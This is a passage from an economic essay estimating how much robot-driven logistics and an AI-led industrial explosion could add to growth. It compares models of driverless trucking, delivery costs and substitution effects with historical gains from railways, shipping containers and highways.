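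Vernon also argues that logistics robots matter far more than factory robots. Making the phone case costs perhaps $0.50, so a robot arm in the factory might save a few cents, while cheap delivery would save about $5. This is true of phone cases, but factory robots look much more important if they mainly make other robots.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that AI can already do people's thinking for them. At first the AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold by doubling workers' productivity, tripling output through better management and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. The estimate is generous. The tripling, for example, assumes that ordinary firms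 would do as well as today's best ones.

Robots then take over the manual work too, including the work of making robots. From that point the number of workers no longer limits output, and growth depends on how fast factories can produce more factories:

years to double = value of the capital ÷ (value it produces in a year × share reinvested)

American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. If they reinvested all of that value, their capital would double in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

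The second estimate calculates how quickly a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation. Forethought then lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, because new factories take time and money to build, and then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers. Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper. In a final stage, tiny machines would copy themselves in days or weeks, an idea based mainly on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

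Both estimates assume that all output is reinvested and none is consumed. Tom Davidson acknowledged this in the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, which he wrote with Rose Hadshar. Today's economy reinvests only about 20% of its output, and at that rate the number of robots would take five times as long to double, or about five years.

The most careful version is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested all its output in the industries that make machines. He finds that it would double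 about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

The result does not depend heavily on cheap robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of the technical papers behind the essay, Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and finds that the economy doubles in about 15 months with factories running at their present hours. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in just over two years.

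Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start growing at that speed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift from consumer goods to machinery, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes to investment and construction has a six-month delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 years.

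People would presumably want to consume some of the output, and Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half of it would double every 20 months. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* worried instead that demand would be too low, asking who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that bringing everyone up to a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times the world's present output. He also expects rival countries to keep investing to avoid falling behind.

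These scenarios concern all physical labour, and logistics, which accounts for about 5% of private-sector jobs in the United States, is only one of its uses. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, the main products are machinery, materials, energy and factories, and almost nothing is delivered to homes. He uses humanoids in his calculation only as a conservative stand-in, and notes that driverless vehicles would be a better way to automate delivery. If the scenario came true, its effect would far exceed the internet's, but most of that effect would come from AI and from robots outside logistics.

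### The forecast of half of world GDP

*Android Dreams* (2025) is a twenty-year robotics forecast by a developer who had built AI for robots at Tesla and the start-up Dyna. Its main prediction is that AI-controlled robots will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045. The developer also expects robots to outnumber people by then, according to Mike Gold's *Future of Robotics Predictions*, which reproduces the announcement.

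The forecast is a story about invented companies that begins with logistics. From 2026 a start-up rents out package-sorting robots, charging for each hour they work. It trains the robots on recordings of people operating them remotely. By 2030 it has more than 100,000 robots in laundries, food plants and warehouses, but each new job takes months of data collection. Humanoids that learn from videos of people at work then move into manufacturing and farming. Shortly after 2030, a lab finds a way to train robots on ordinary video, and the resulting model can do most tasks in places not covered by its training. Robots also build more robots, and costs fall by 20% each time production doubles.

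If robots came to produce half of GDP, the economic gain would depend on how much of their output added to what people produce and how much replaced it. If robots added as much output as people would produce without them, the world economy would be twice as large in 2045 as it would be otherwise. That is about 3.5 percentage points of extra growth a year for twenty years, compared with the 0.73 points a year that IT added in the United States for nine years. If robots mostly took over work that people already do, they could reach half of GDP with far less growth.

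Very cheap robots would also make the target harder to reach. World GDP is roughly $110 trillion, so robots would have to generate $55 trillion a year in revenue to account for half of it. At $1 an hour and 8,000 hours a year each, that would take about 7 billion robots, nearly one for every person alive today. RethinkX expects the hourly cost to fall below $0.10 before 2045, and at $0.10 it would take almost 70 billion.

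Other forecasters expect much less. Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman Sachs forecast a $38 billion humanoid market in 2035, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), though that figure excludes the value of the work the robots do.

### Data, hands, materials and energy

Language models learned from the text of the internet, and no comparable source of data exists for robots. *Android Dreams* estimates that the largest collection of recorded robot actions is less than 0.01% of the size of a leading language model's training data. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) also says that further progress in robotics depends on high-quality training data. The scenario in *Android Dreams* assumes that a breakthrough in learning from video will overcome this shortage, but the breakthrough may not happen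 on schedule.

Robots collect data as they work, so the data shortage could ease as companies deploy more of them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model economy in which data from production widens the range of tasks that machines can do. Growth in that economy is limited if only data or only machines increase, but explosive if both do. The first robots would still have to be useful enough for someone to buy them.

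Even a well-trained robot needs a capable body. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself going without people. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week will never pay for itself. He adds that six years earlier he thought sidewalk delivery robots were about to spread everywhere, and they still have not. Cotra thinks weak control software holds robots back more than weak bodies do. She puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

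The roboticist Rodney Brooks is blunter, and calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoids in the home "pure fantasy thinking", according to Fortune. Binder answers doubts about dexterity by pointing to amputees who farm and weld with a simple split hook. This is good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work when a capable mind controls them, but it does not address wear and repair.

Robots may manage most physical tasks but not all. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, because workers from the other 19 tasks could move over. This holds only if displaced workers can learn and reach the remaining task. Lee's examples, such as repairing cables in crawl spaces or clearing a fault at a mine in Chile, suggest that the leftover jobs would be scattered and awkward. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's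 Model* (2025), machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work only after 92, and labour keeps about half of all income in between. These dates follow from assumed computing costs, so they illustrate a possible lag rather than predict one.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* sets out a related objection from economists. Growth by reinvestment continues at full speed only if doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If something else stays scarce, output less than doubles and growth slows. How much it slows depends on the size of the shortfall. If doubling the machines raised output by 87%, for example, the growth rate would halve only after the stock of machines had grown a thousandfold, so a shortfall of that size would not keep growth near ordinary rates.

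Scarce materials might slow growth. A critic in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine takes over a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then more than four years to plan and build. Davidson replied that robots could build many mines at once, so output could double in less than three years even if each mine took three years to build. He did not address the decade of exploration. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier ore would slow growth very little. He makes an exception for oil, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

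Energy is a tighter limit. Today's solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and a solar-powered economy cannot double faster than that without better panels. Using a different method, Binder similarly concludes that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he identifies energy as the sector that limits growth most with current technology. These limits would slow the explosion without preventing it, so the dispute is mostly about whether machines can do nearly all physical work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only because full automation may never arrive.

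Factories would also need time to make the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would allow about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even 10 million robots a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

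Drones face no such shortage. Manufacturers made about 16 million in 2025, and Denain and Rivière think they could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 after a similar surge in demand. Denain and Rivière also expect warehouse robots to work without fully dexterous hands. The machines in Vernon's system could therefore become common years before general-purpose humanoids do.

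## What economic models estimate

Vernon's figures show how far the price of a delivery might fall, but they don't show how much richer the country would be. Economists usually work that out with a theorem from Hulten (1978), *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. A small productivity gain in one industry raises total productivity by that gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For the whole economy:

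growth in total productivity = sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth in the industry's total factor productivity)

Sales across all industries add up to more than GDP because firms buy from one another. If a haulier charges a cheese maker $20 to deliver milk, that $20 is also part of the $200 the cheese maker charges a shop. Hulten explains that the double counting is correct here because when the haulier becomes more efficient, some of the extra output goes to final customers and the rest goes to other firms, which can then produce more.

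If logistics costs 10% of GDP, as Vernon says, and automation removes 40% of that cost, output makes a one-time gain of about 4% (0.10 × 0.40). With Kearney's latest figure for logistics, 7.8% of GDP, the gain would be 3.1%. Spread over 20 years, a 4% gain adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, and none after that. By comparison, the increase in IT's contribution after 1995 added 0.73 points a year for nine years.

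Hulten assumed competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input exactly doubles output. Delivery doesn't fit the second assumption well. A van that costs $300 a day to run delivers 100 parcels at $3 each or 150 at $2 each, so more orders would lower the cost per parcel, a saving that the formula leaves out.

### Wages instead of sales

The effect on GDP depends on what becomes more efficient. *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022) estimates that American trucking, including the trucks that firms run for themselves, had an output of $873 billion in 2018, equal to about 4.2% of GDP. If trucking needed 10% less of every input, including fuel and vehicles, GDP would rise by about 0.4%.

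Robots mainly save labour, however. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that the effect of a labour-saving change on GDP is weighted by the industry's wage bill as a share of GDP. Trucking paid its employees $216 billion in 2018, about 1% of GDP, so a 10% cut in the labour it needs would raise GDP by only about 0.1%.

The same rule gives a rough answer for logistics workers in general.

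| Workers | Basis | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Trucking, including firms' own trucks | $216 billion in pay and benefits, 2018 | 1.05% |
| Warehousing and storage | 1.85 million people at $60,000 each | 0.36% |
| Van and courier drivers | 1.5 million people at $60,000 each | 0.29% |
| Total | | 1.70% |

The trucking row includes office staff and assumes that the industry's share of GDP has stayed the same since 2018. The $60,000 for pay and benefits and the number of van drivers are round-number assumptions. If robots took over 80% of this work and cost half as much as the people they replaced, the gain would be 1.7% × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.7% of GDP. Spread over 20 years, that adds 0.03 percentage points a year to growth. Even if the robots were free, the gain would be only 1.4% of GDP.

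The table leaves out staff in retailers' own warehouses, but doubling the warehouse row would raise the 0.7% only to 0.8%. The 4% is much larger because it includes assumed savings on fuel, vehicles, buildings and stock as well as wages. Replacing workers with cheaper machines would fall far short of 4%, so reaching it would also require firms to run fewer depots, hold less stock and use their vehicles for more hours a day.

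### A model of driverless long-haul trucking

Taylor and Waschik tested one part of this in much more detail. They used a general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices, wages and spending across a whole economy adjust to a change in one industry. Their model, USAGE-Hwy, covers the United States and treats hauliers and firms' own truck fleets as separate industries. Firms choose the cheapest mix of workers, machines and materials, and households spend within their incomes. Workers and capital are limited, so an expanding industry has to draw them from elsewhere. Simpler input-output models assume an unlimited supply of both and tend to exaggerate the benefits of new projects.

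Taylor and Waschik ran the model from 2021 to 2050 with ordinary trucks, ran it again with driverless ones, and compared the results. No haulier could buy a driverless truck in 2021, and they chose that starting date only to explore the consequences. They considered three speeds of adoption. After ten years, about 95% of trucking firms have begun to buy driverless trucks on the fast path, 60% on the medium path and 30% on the slow one. Long-haul trucks last about nine years, so each of these firms replaces a ninth of its long-haul fleet each year. The driverless share of the fleet never exceeds 80%, since hazardous, valuable and cross-border loads would still need a person. On the fast path, it reaches 48% in 2030 and 80% by 2040.

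| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Drivers | None on a converted truck |
| Trucks affected | Long-haul only: 52% of heavy-truck drivers at hauliers, 8% of those in other firms |
| Extra cost per truck | $100,000 at first, falling to $50,000, and due again at each replacement |
| Capital | 45% less per unit of output, because trucks need not stop for drivers to rest |
| Fuel | 5.2% less |
| Safety | 161 fewer deaths a year at 2018 traffic levels, valued at $10.5 million each |

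Taylor and Waschik estimate that automated trucks would make GDP in 2050 0.35% to 0.40% higher than it would be with ordinary trucks, equivalent to $72 billion to $84 billion in the 2018 economy. With fast adoption, welfare, which also counts lower medical bills and fewer road deaths, would rise by 0.45%. Trucking companies' output would grow by about 8%, partly by taking freight from ships, aircraft and railways, whose output would fall by about 10%. Taylor and Waschik expect few layoffs.

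The gain of 0.40% in 2050 comes mostly from savings on labour and capital in haulage and from extra investment across the economy. Hauliers' wage bill is 0.57% of GDP, and they need 24% less labour, which gives 0.14%. The same calculation for the labour of firms' own fleets adds 0.03%, and savings on capital in both industries add 0.07%. These total about 0.23% of GDP, which matches the rule for wage bills. Most of the rest comes from investment, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to build more machines and buildings throughout the economy, and this extra capital adds 0.17%.

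Hulten similarly found in earlier work that counting the capital that productivity growth makes possible nearly doubled technology's contribution to American growth. On that basis, the 0.7% estimated from the wage bills above might become 1.2% to 1.4% in the long run.

The capital saving is the weakest of these assumptions. Taylor and Waschik took the 45% from a McKinsey estimate of how much automation would cut a truck's total cost of ownership. That total normally includes the driver's pay, so the model probably counts some of the labour saving twice. Without any capital saving, the direct gain would fall from 0.23% to about 0.16%.

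Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study covers only long-haul driving, which employs 29% of heavy-truck drivers. If machines took over 80% of all heavy-truck driving, the direct labour saving would rise from 0.16% of GDP to about 0.6%. The study's technology costs may also be out of date. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking*, a slide presentation from October 2025, notes that the research dates from 2019 and 2020 and that lidar, the laser sensor many driverless vehicles use, has dropped from $75,000 to as little as $500 for cars. Cheaper equipment would change the estimate little, because the added equipment costs only about $4.5 billion a year by 2050, compared with a gain of $72 billion to $84 billion. The presentation also points out a larger omission, the additional local deliveries that more long-haul freight would require.

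IT's larger contribution after 1995 raised output per hour in nonfarm business by nearly 7%, which comes to about 5% of GDP because nonfarm business is three-quarters of the economy. The gain from driverless long-haul trucks is less than a tenth of that. The trucking study was not meant to cover all of hyperlogistics, and it leaves out warehouses, vans, drones and shorter truck trips.

### Estimates for all driverless vehicles

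Much larger numbers are in circulation. In Clements and Kockelman's *Economic Effects of Automated Vehicles*, the annual benefit of driverless vehicles to the United States is $1.2 trillion, or about 8% of GDP. The total comes from a long list of separate effects:

| Effect | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer collisions | 488 |
| Time that drivers can use for something else | 448 |
| Changes in 13 industries, including freight at 100 | 418 |
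| Collision savings already counted in the industries | −138 |
| Total | 1,217 |

Freight accounts for $100 billion, a little more than half a percent of GDP, which is close to Taylor and Waschik's estimate for trucking. Most of the remaining $1.1 trillion comes from private cars, and hyperlogistics would bring little of it because robot vans don't save commuters time on the way to work.

Two of the largest items would also barely show up in GDP. If a commuter reads a novel instead of watching the road, GDP does not change. Much of the benefit of fewer crashes is lives saved and pain avoided, which GDP leaves out. Safety is a small item in the trucking study because Taylor and Waschik counted only crashes that involved a single large truck. The 161 deaths they counted are valued at $1.7 billion a year, compared with Clements and Kockelman's $488 billion for all collisions.

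The industry figures also include some double counting. Clements and Kockelman reasonably count insurers' lost revenue as a saving for customers, but they also count carmakers' extra revenue as a benefit. A household that spent $300 less on insurance and $300 more on a car would appear to gain $600. Clements and Kockelman also don't subtract the cost of making the vehicles driverless, as Taylor and Waschik noticed, and they describe their own estimates as "largely speculative". Montgomery (2018) tried to remove the double counting and estimated the benefit at $275 billion to $800 billion a year if most American vehicles were already driverless, or 1.3% to 3.9% of GDP in 2018.

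Clifford Winston and Quentin Karpilow made an even bolder estimate, for the effect of congestion on growth. Simply comparing cities would not work, because a booming city has crowded roads. In *A New Route to Increasing Economic Growth* (Winston and Karpilow, 2017), they looked for something that changed congestion without depending on the local economy. They used the sales taxes that Californian counties have adopted at various times to pay for roads, arguing that the timing depended on local politics. With data on urban areas from 1982 to 2011, they found:

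extra growth in a year = 0.0258 × ln(congestion before ÷ congestion after)

Winston and Karpilow then assumed that congestion would halve once half of all cars were driverless. The formula gives 0.0258 × ln 2, or 1.8 percentage points of extra growth, which would have added $268 billion to American GDP in one year. They also reported a lower figure, $214 billion, which assumes that the effect is a fifth smaller outside California because California's roads are unusually crowded. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Winston and Karpilow, 2020) gives the gain as "at least 1 percentage point" a year.

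A gain of 1.8 points a year would be more than twice IT's extra contribution, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The average car commuter in Winston and Karpilow's data lost 34 hours a year to traffic. Halving that would add less than 1% to a working year, even if commuters spent all 17 saved hours at work. Better roads might also help firms find workers and suppliers, as they argue, but to produce a 1.8-point gain, that benefit would have to be larger than the time saved and recur every year. Delays in their data ranged from 2 to 89 hours, so the formula, taken literally, implies that the least congested place would grow almost ten points a year faster than the most congested one.

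The road taxes are also a weak test. Winston and Karpilow found that more road money was associated with more congestion until the total reached about 7% of a county's annual sales tax base, which would take an average county about 40 years. They suggest roadworks may be the reason. If so, much of the evidence comes from places with ongoing roadworks, which can affect local business in ways unrelated to commuting delays.

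Driverless cars also might not reduce congestion at all. The assumption that they would halve it came from earlier work that Kockelman co-wrote. According to the transport research group Mobility Lab, Kockelman also expects people to take longer trips and trips they now avoid, and some freight to move from rail to road. Clements and Kockelman accept that this extra travel could make congestion worse, although cars that follow one another more closely might make up for it. Delivery robots could also add traffic if each carried only one order.

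| Study | What it covers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Waschik | Long-haul trucks, after paying for the technology | 0.35% to 0.40% of GDP by 2050 |
| Montgomery | All vehicles, with double counting reduced | 1.3% to 3.9% of GDP |
| Clements and Kockelman | All vehicles, without the cost of the technology | About 8% of GDP |
| Winston and Karpilow (2017) | Less congestion | 1.8 points of extra growth in a year |

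For freight, the first row is the best guide, though it covers only a small part of hyperlogistics.

### When only one step gets cheaper

Suppose a delivery costs $8, with $2 for picking the order, $4 for driving and $2 for handing it over. If driverless vans cut the cost of driving by 90%, the delivery still costs $4.40, because picking and handover cost as much as before.

| | Picking | Driving | Handover | Total | Saving |
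|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 | |
| Driving 90% cheaper | $2.00 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $4.40 | 45% |
| Picking 90% cheaper as well | $0.20 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $2.60 | 68% |
| All three 90% cheaper | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 90% |

Even free driving would save only half of the $8. McCurrach's target of less than a dollar is possible only if all three steps become cheap. In the third row, handover makes up more than three-quarters of the remaining cost.

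In practice the first saving could be even smaller. The driver usually carries the parcel to the door, so if a self-driving van cannot hand it over, someone still has to ride along and the firm would pay for almost the same hours as before. Taylor and Waschik chose long-haul trucking partly because those drivers have fewer duties besides driving.

Faster vehicles do little to shorten a delivery that consists mostly of waiting. An order that waits 50 minutes for a picker, travels for 20 minutes and waits another 10 at the door takes 80 minutes. Doubling the vehicle's speed saves only 10 minutes.

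When some industries improve quickly and others hardly at all, people spend a growing share of their income on the slow ones, which holds back overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it lowered cumulative US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. A city with cheap robot vans but expensive handovers would have the same problem on a small scale.

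### What happens when the change is large

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with the electricity industry, which each have sales of about 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that an equal drop in productivity in either would reduce GDP equally. However, shoppers could switch to other stores, while factories and hospitals cannot manage without electricity. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for such differences, the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output nearly tripled, from 0.23% to 0.61%.

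For improvements, the effect depends on how much more of the cheaper thing people buy. If they buy hardly any more of it, its share of spending shrinks, and each further improvement is worth less. If they buy much more, the share grows, and so does the value of the next improvement. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, as Dolfen and colleagues did for shops and websites. At an elasticity of 2, people buy about 2% more logistics relative to everything else when its relative price falls by 1%. Here is the earlier example again, with logistics at 10% of spending and its cost falling by 40%:

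| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output | Logistics' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people buy no more of it relative to other things) | 4.2% | 6% |
| 1 (its share of spending stays the same) | 5.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 16% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 34% |

The last row is hard to believe because logistics would take a third of everything people spend. The simple estimate of 4% is close to the first row but would be clearly too low if demand grew as in the third row.

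Baqaee and Farhi report that industries mostly complement one another, with elasticities of substitution below 1, while competing firms within an industry are good substitutes. Freight between factories is more like a complement, since a steel mill would not buy much more ore just because trucking became cheaper. Home delivery is more like a substitute because it competes directly with a trip to the shop. Rapid growth in demand is therefore more plausible for parcels and groceries than for pallets, though parcels start from only 0.8% of GDP.

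The formula leaves out goods that nobody sells yet, because their share of GDP is zero. For example, a town might have no hot-soup delivery because the courier costs more than the soup. If cheap drones led to ten million bowls a year, and customers would have paid $3 more per bowl than the price, the gain would be $30 million a year, which no one could predict from today's accounts.

These models also assume that human labour remains scarce. In Taylor and Waschik's model, displaced drivers move to other work and the total supply of labour stays fixed, so automating trucking can add only a little to the economy. In Binder's 2026 calculations, machines do all the work, including making more machines, and the economy doubles in a year or two. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether robots will be able to do nearly every job besides trucking.

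### The value of shopping time

GDP includes the fee for a delivery but not the customer's own unpaid trip to the shop, so it leaves out the time saved when a delivery replaces that trip. That time could be a large part of the benefit of hyperlogistics.

Americans spend about half an hour a day shopping for goods and travelling to and from shops, according to the American Time Use Survey. That comes to 50 billion hours a year for the roughly 275 million people aged 15 and over. Those hours are worth $1.15 trillion, or 3.7% of GDP, at the $23 an hour that Dolfen and colleagues use to value drivers' time. Delivery could not save all of that time, because people would still have to choose what to buy and some enjoy going to shops. If hyperlogistics saved a third of it, the gain would be about 1.2% of GDP, similar to the estimated total gain from online shopping so far.

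Shoppers' choices suggest a smaller figure. Many could already have their groceries delivered for about $6 but go to the shop instead, so avoiding the trip must be worth less than $6 to them, even if estimates based on the value of their time are higher. Suppose the fee fell to $1 and 130 million households each replaced two such trips a week. If the value of avoiding a trip were spread evenly between $1 and $6, the average gain after the fee would be $2.50 a trip. The total would be about $34 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP.

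The two results differ by a factor of ten, partly because the second assumes that only the price of delivery changes, not the speed. Some people go to the shop because they need something immediately. A parent who runs out of nappies at seven in the evening can't wait for free next-day delivery, but might pay much more than $6 to get them in ten minutes. The value of saved shopping time therefore depends heavily on how much people will pay for speed.

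## What railways, containers, highways and big retailers did

Nobody knows how firms and shoppers would respond to very cheap delivery. But the cost of moving goods has fallen steeply several times before, and economists have estimated the economic benefit of each fall. For American railways alone, their estimates range from about 3% of national output to more than a quarter.

### Railways and the wagon trip

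In the United States in 1890, moving a ton one mile cost 23.1 cents by wagon, 0.63 cents by rail and 0.49 cents by river. Shifting a ton from one kind of transport to another cost 50 cents. The economic historian Robert Fogel published these rates in 1964, and Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, still uses them. Railways were 97% cheaper than wagons but slightly dearer than boats, so they helped most where the alternative was a long wagon trip to the water. Take a ton of wheat on a farm 40 miles from a river landing and 5 miles from a station, bound for a market 800 miles away:

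| | By river | By rail |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon | $9.24 | $1.16 |
| Transfer | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 800 miles | $3.92 | $5.04 |
| Total | $13.66 | $6.70 |

The railway saves the farmer about $7 a ton, entirely because the wagon trip is shorter.

Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost the United States in 1890 to use rivers, canals and wagons instead of railways. Economists call this extra cost the social saving. He put it at 2.7% of GDP, much of it from the lost value of farmland too far from water to be worth farming. He regarded this figure as an upper bound. A farmer who has to pay $7 more a ton can ship less or grow something else, so the true loss should be smaller than the extra cost of shipping the same goods without railways. On this reasoning, no single technology could account for much of a country's growth.

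Comparing counties that had railways with counties that did not would be a poor check on Fogel, because by 1890 the lines reached almost everywhere and affected even places without a station. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, therefore calculated each county's market access, meaning how many people its producers could reach cheaply:

market access of a county ≈ sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

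The trade cost is the price of goods on arrival divided by their price at the start, and θ sets how quickly trade falls as that ratio rises. If θ is 8, for example, a city counts about twice as much toward market access when freight adds 10% to the price of goods instead of 20%. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that farmland became more valuable where market access improved. In their model, workers and capital can move to wherever they earn most, so the gain goes to landowners. They estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, a yearly loss equal to 3.2% of GDP.

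That is close to Fogel's answer. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, got a far larger one by dropping the assumption that businesses were already the right size. In the manufacturing census, factories in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take the other 20 cents as a sign that factories were too small, perhaps because owners could not borrow or kept output low to keep prices high. If a new railway lets a mill that spends $80,000 a year making $100,000 of cloth grow by a tenth, the mill sells $10,000 more cloth and uses $8,000 more materials, labour and capital. The country gains $2,000 a year even though the mill is no better at weaving, and that gain does not show up in freight bills or land prices.

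Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7% lower without railways. By productivity they mean the value of output minus the cost of all inputs. Most of the loss comes from one multiplication:

average gap between inputs' value and their cost (0.132) × fall in inputs (1.11 in logs) × total sales ÷ GDP (1.6) = 0.234, or about 21%

The rest arises because production would also have shifted away from counties with unusually wide gaps. A fall of 1.11 in logs means the economy would have used two-thirds fewer inputs. The fall is so large because Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that without railways fewer people would have lived in the United States, by enough to keep those who remained as well off as before. The population would have been 66% smaller.

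| Estimate | Where the loss appears | Loss without railways, 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Freight costs and abandoned farmland | 2.7% of GDP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Farmland values | 3.2% of GDP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Smaller or misplaced production | 5.5%, or 8.2% with Fogel's 2.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population free to fall | The same, in a much smaller country | 26.7% |

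The 8.2% is a better guide to hyperlogistics than the 26.7%, because cheap delivery is unlikely to triple a rich country's population. Workers would have lost more than 8.2%, though. In the version with an unchanged population, their living standards fall by a third because people crowd onto land near the waterways and pay more for goods.

Both of Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figures depend on reading the spare 20 cents as a sign of factories that were too small. If part of that gap covered costs that the census takers missed, the gain shrinks, and if all of it did, the method gives only the freight saving. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also assume that farms had the same gaps as factories. Without that assumption, the loss falls from 26.7% to 16.5%.

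### Containers and the cost of handling

Until the late 1950s, dockers loaded ships one barrel, sack or crate at a time, and a ship could spend two-thirds of its working life in port. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, cite the bill for sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France. Port costs made up 49% of it and the ocean crossing only 24%. A container, a steel box that a crane can lift straight from a ship on to a truck or train, removed much of that handling. Bernhofen and colleagues collected figures for Britain and Europe from just before and just after the change:

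| | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo moved per hour of dock labour | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| Insurance, Australia–Europe, per ton | £0.24 | £0.04 |
| Cost of money tied up in cargo, Hamburg–Sydney, per ton | £2 | £1 |
| European ports loading for Australia | 11 | 3 |

Journey time between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average ship's stay at one port dropped from 8 days to 11 hours. Shorter stays made larger ships worth building, which cut costs again.

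Bernhofen and colleagues estimated how containers affected trade by comparing trade between pairs of countries before and after both had begun handling containers at a port or railway terminal. Their data covered 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. Among rich countries, trade was 1,240% higher after 15 years, about thirteen times its starting level. Across all countries, it was 900% higher. By the same method, a free trade agreement raised trade by 68%.

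The thirteenfold increase is too large to credit to containers alone. In the sample of all countries, trade between countries that later adopted containers was already growing unusually fast, so some countries probably built container ports because trade was booming. Bernhofen and colleagues therefore also compared goods that fit in a container with goods that did not, such as assembled cars, using a list German engineers drew up in 1968. Trade in goods that fit rose 17.4% more among rich countries and 14.1% more worldwide. This comparison is better evidence of cause, but it misses any benefit that new cranes, railway terminals and schedules brought to other cargo.

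Trade can also grow by much more than income. If a country stops making a $20 shirt and imports one for $19, trade rises by $19 and the buyer gains $1. Ducruet and colleagues estimated the gain in income and living standards with a general equilibrium model of 2,636 cities. Containers led to bigger ships, which need deeper water, so the team used the natural depth of the sea near each port to separate the effect of containers from other causes of growth. Removing containers from the model lowered world welfare by enough to imply that they had raised it by 3.4%. World trade had risen by 4.2 percentage points as a share of GDP.

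The 3.4% is net of the cost of extra land, which forecasts for hyperlogistics tend to leave out. Container terminals need a lot of land, and Seattle's port quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973. Ducruet and colleagues put that cost at 0.28% of world GDP and found that busier ports did not make their cities grow. Vernon's delivery system would need hubs within a few miles of most homes, where land is often expensive.

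### A road network that could be built only once

The United States built most of its interstate highways between the late 1950s and 1973. Fernald's *Roads to Prosperity?* (1997) looked at which industries gained, rather than measuring how far the highways lowered freight costs. If roads raise productivity, industries that run many vehicles should benefit most when the network grows quickly. Those industries should have no special advantage if governments merely build more roads when the economy is booming.

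Fernald studied 29 American industries from 1953 to 1989 and used vehicles' share of each industry's value added to indicate how much it relied on roads. In simplified form, he found:

extra productivity growth = 22 × (industry's vehicle share − average vehicle share) × growth of the road network

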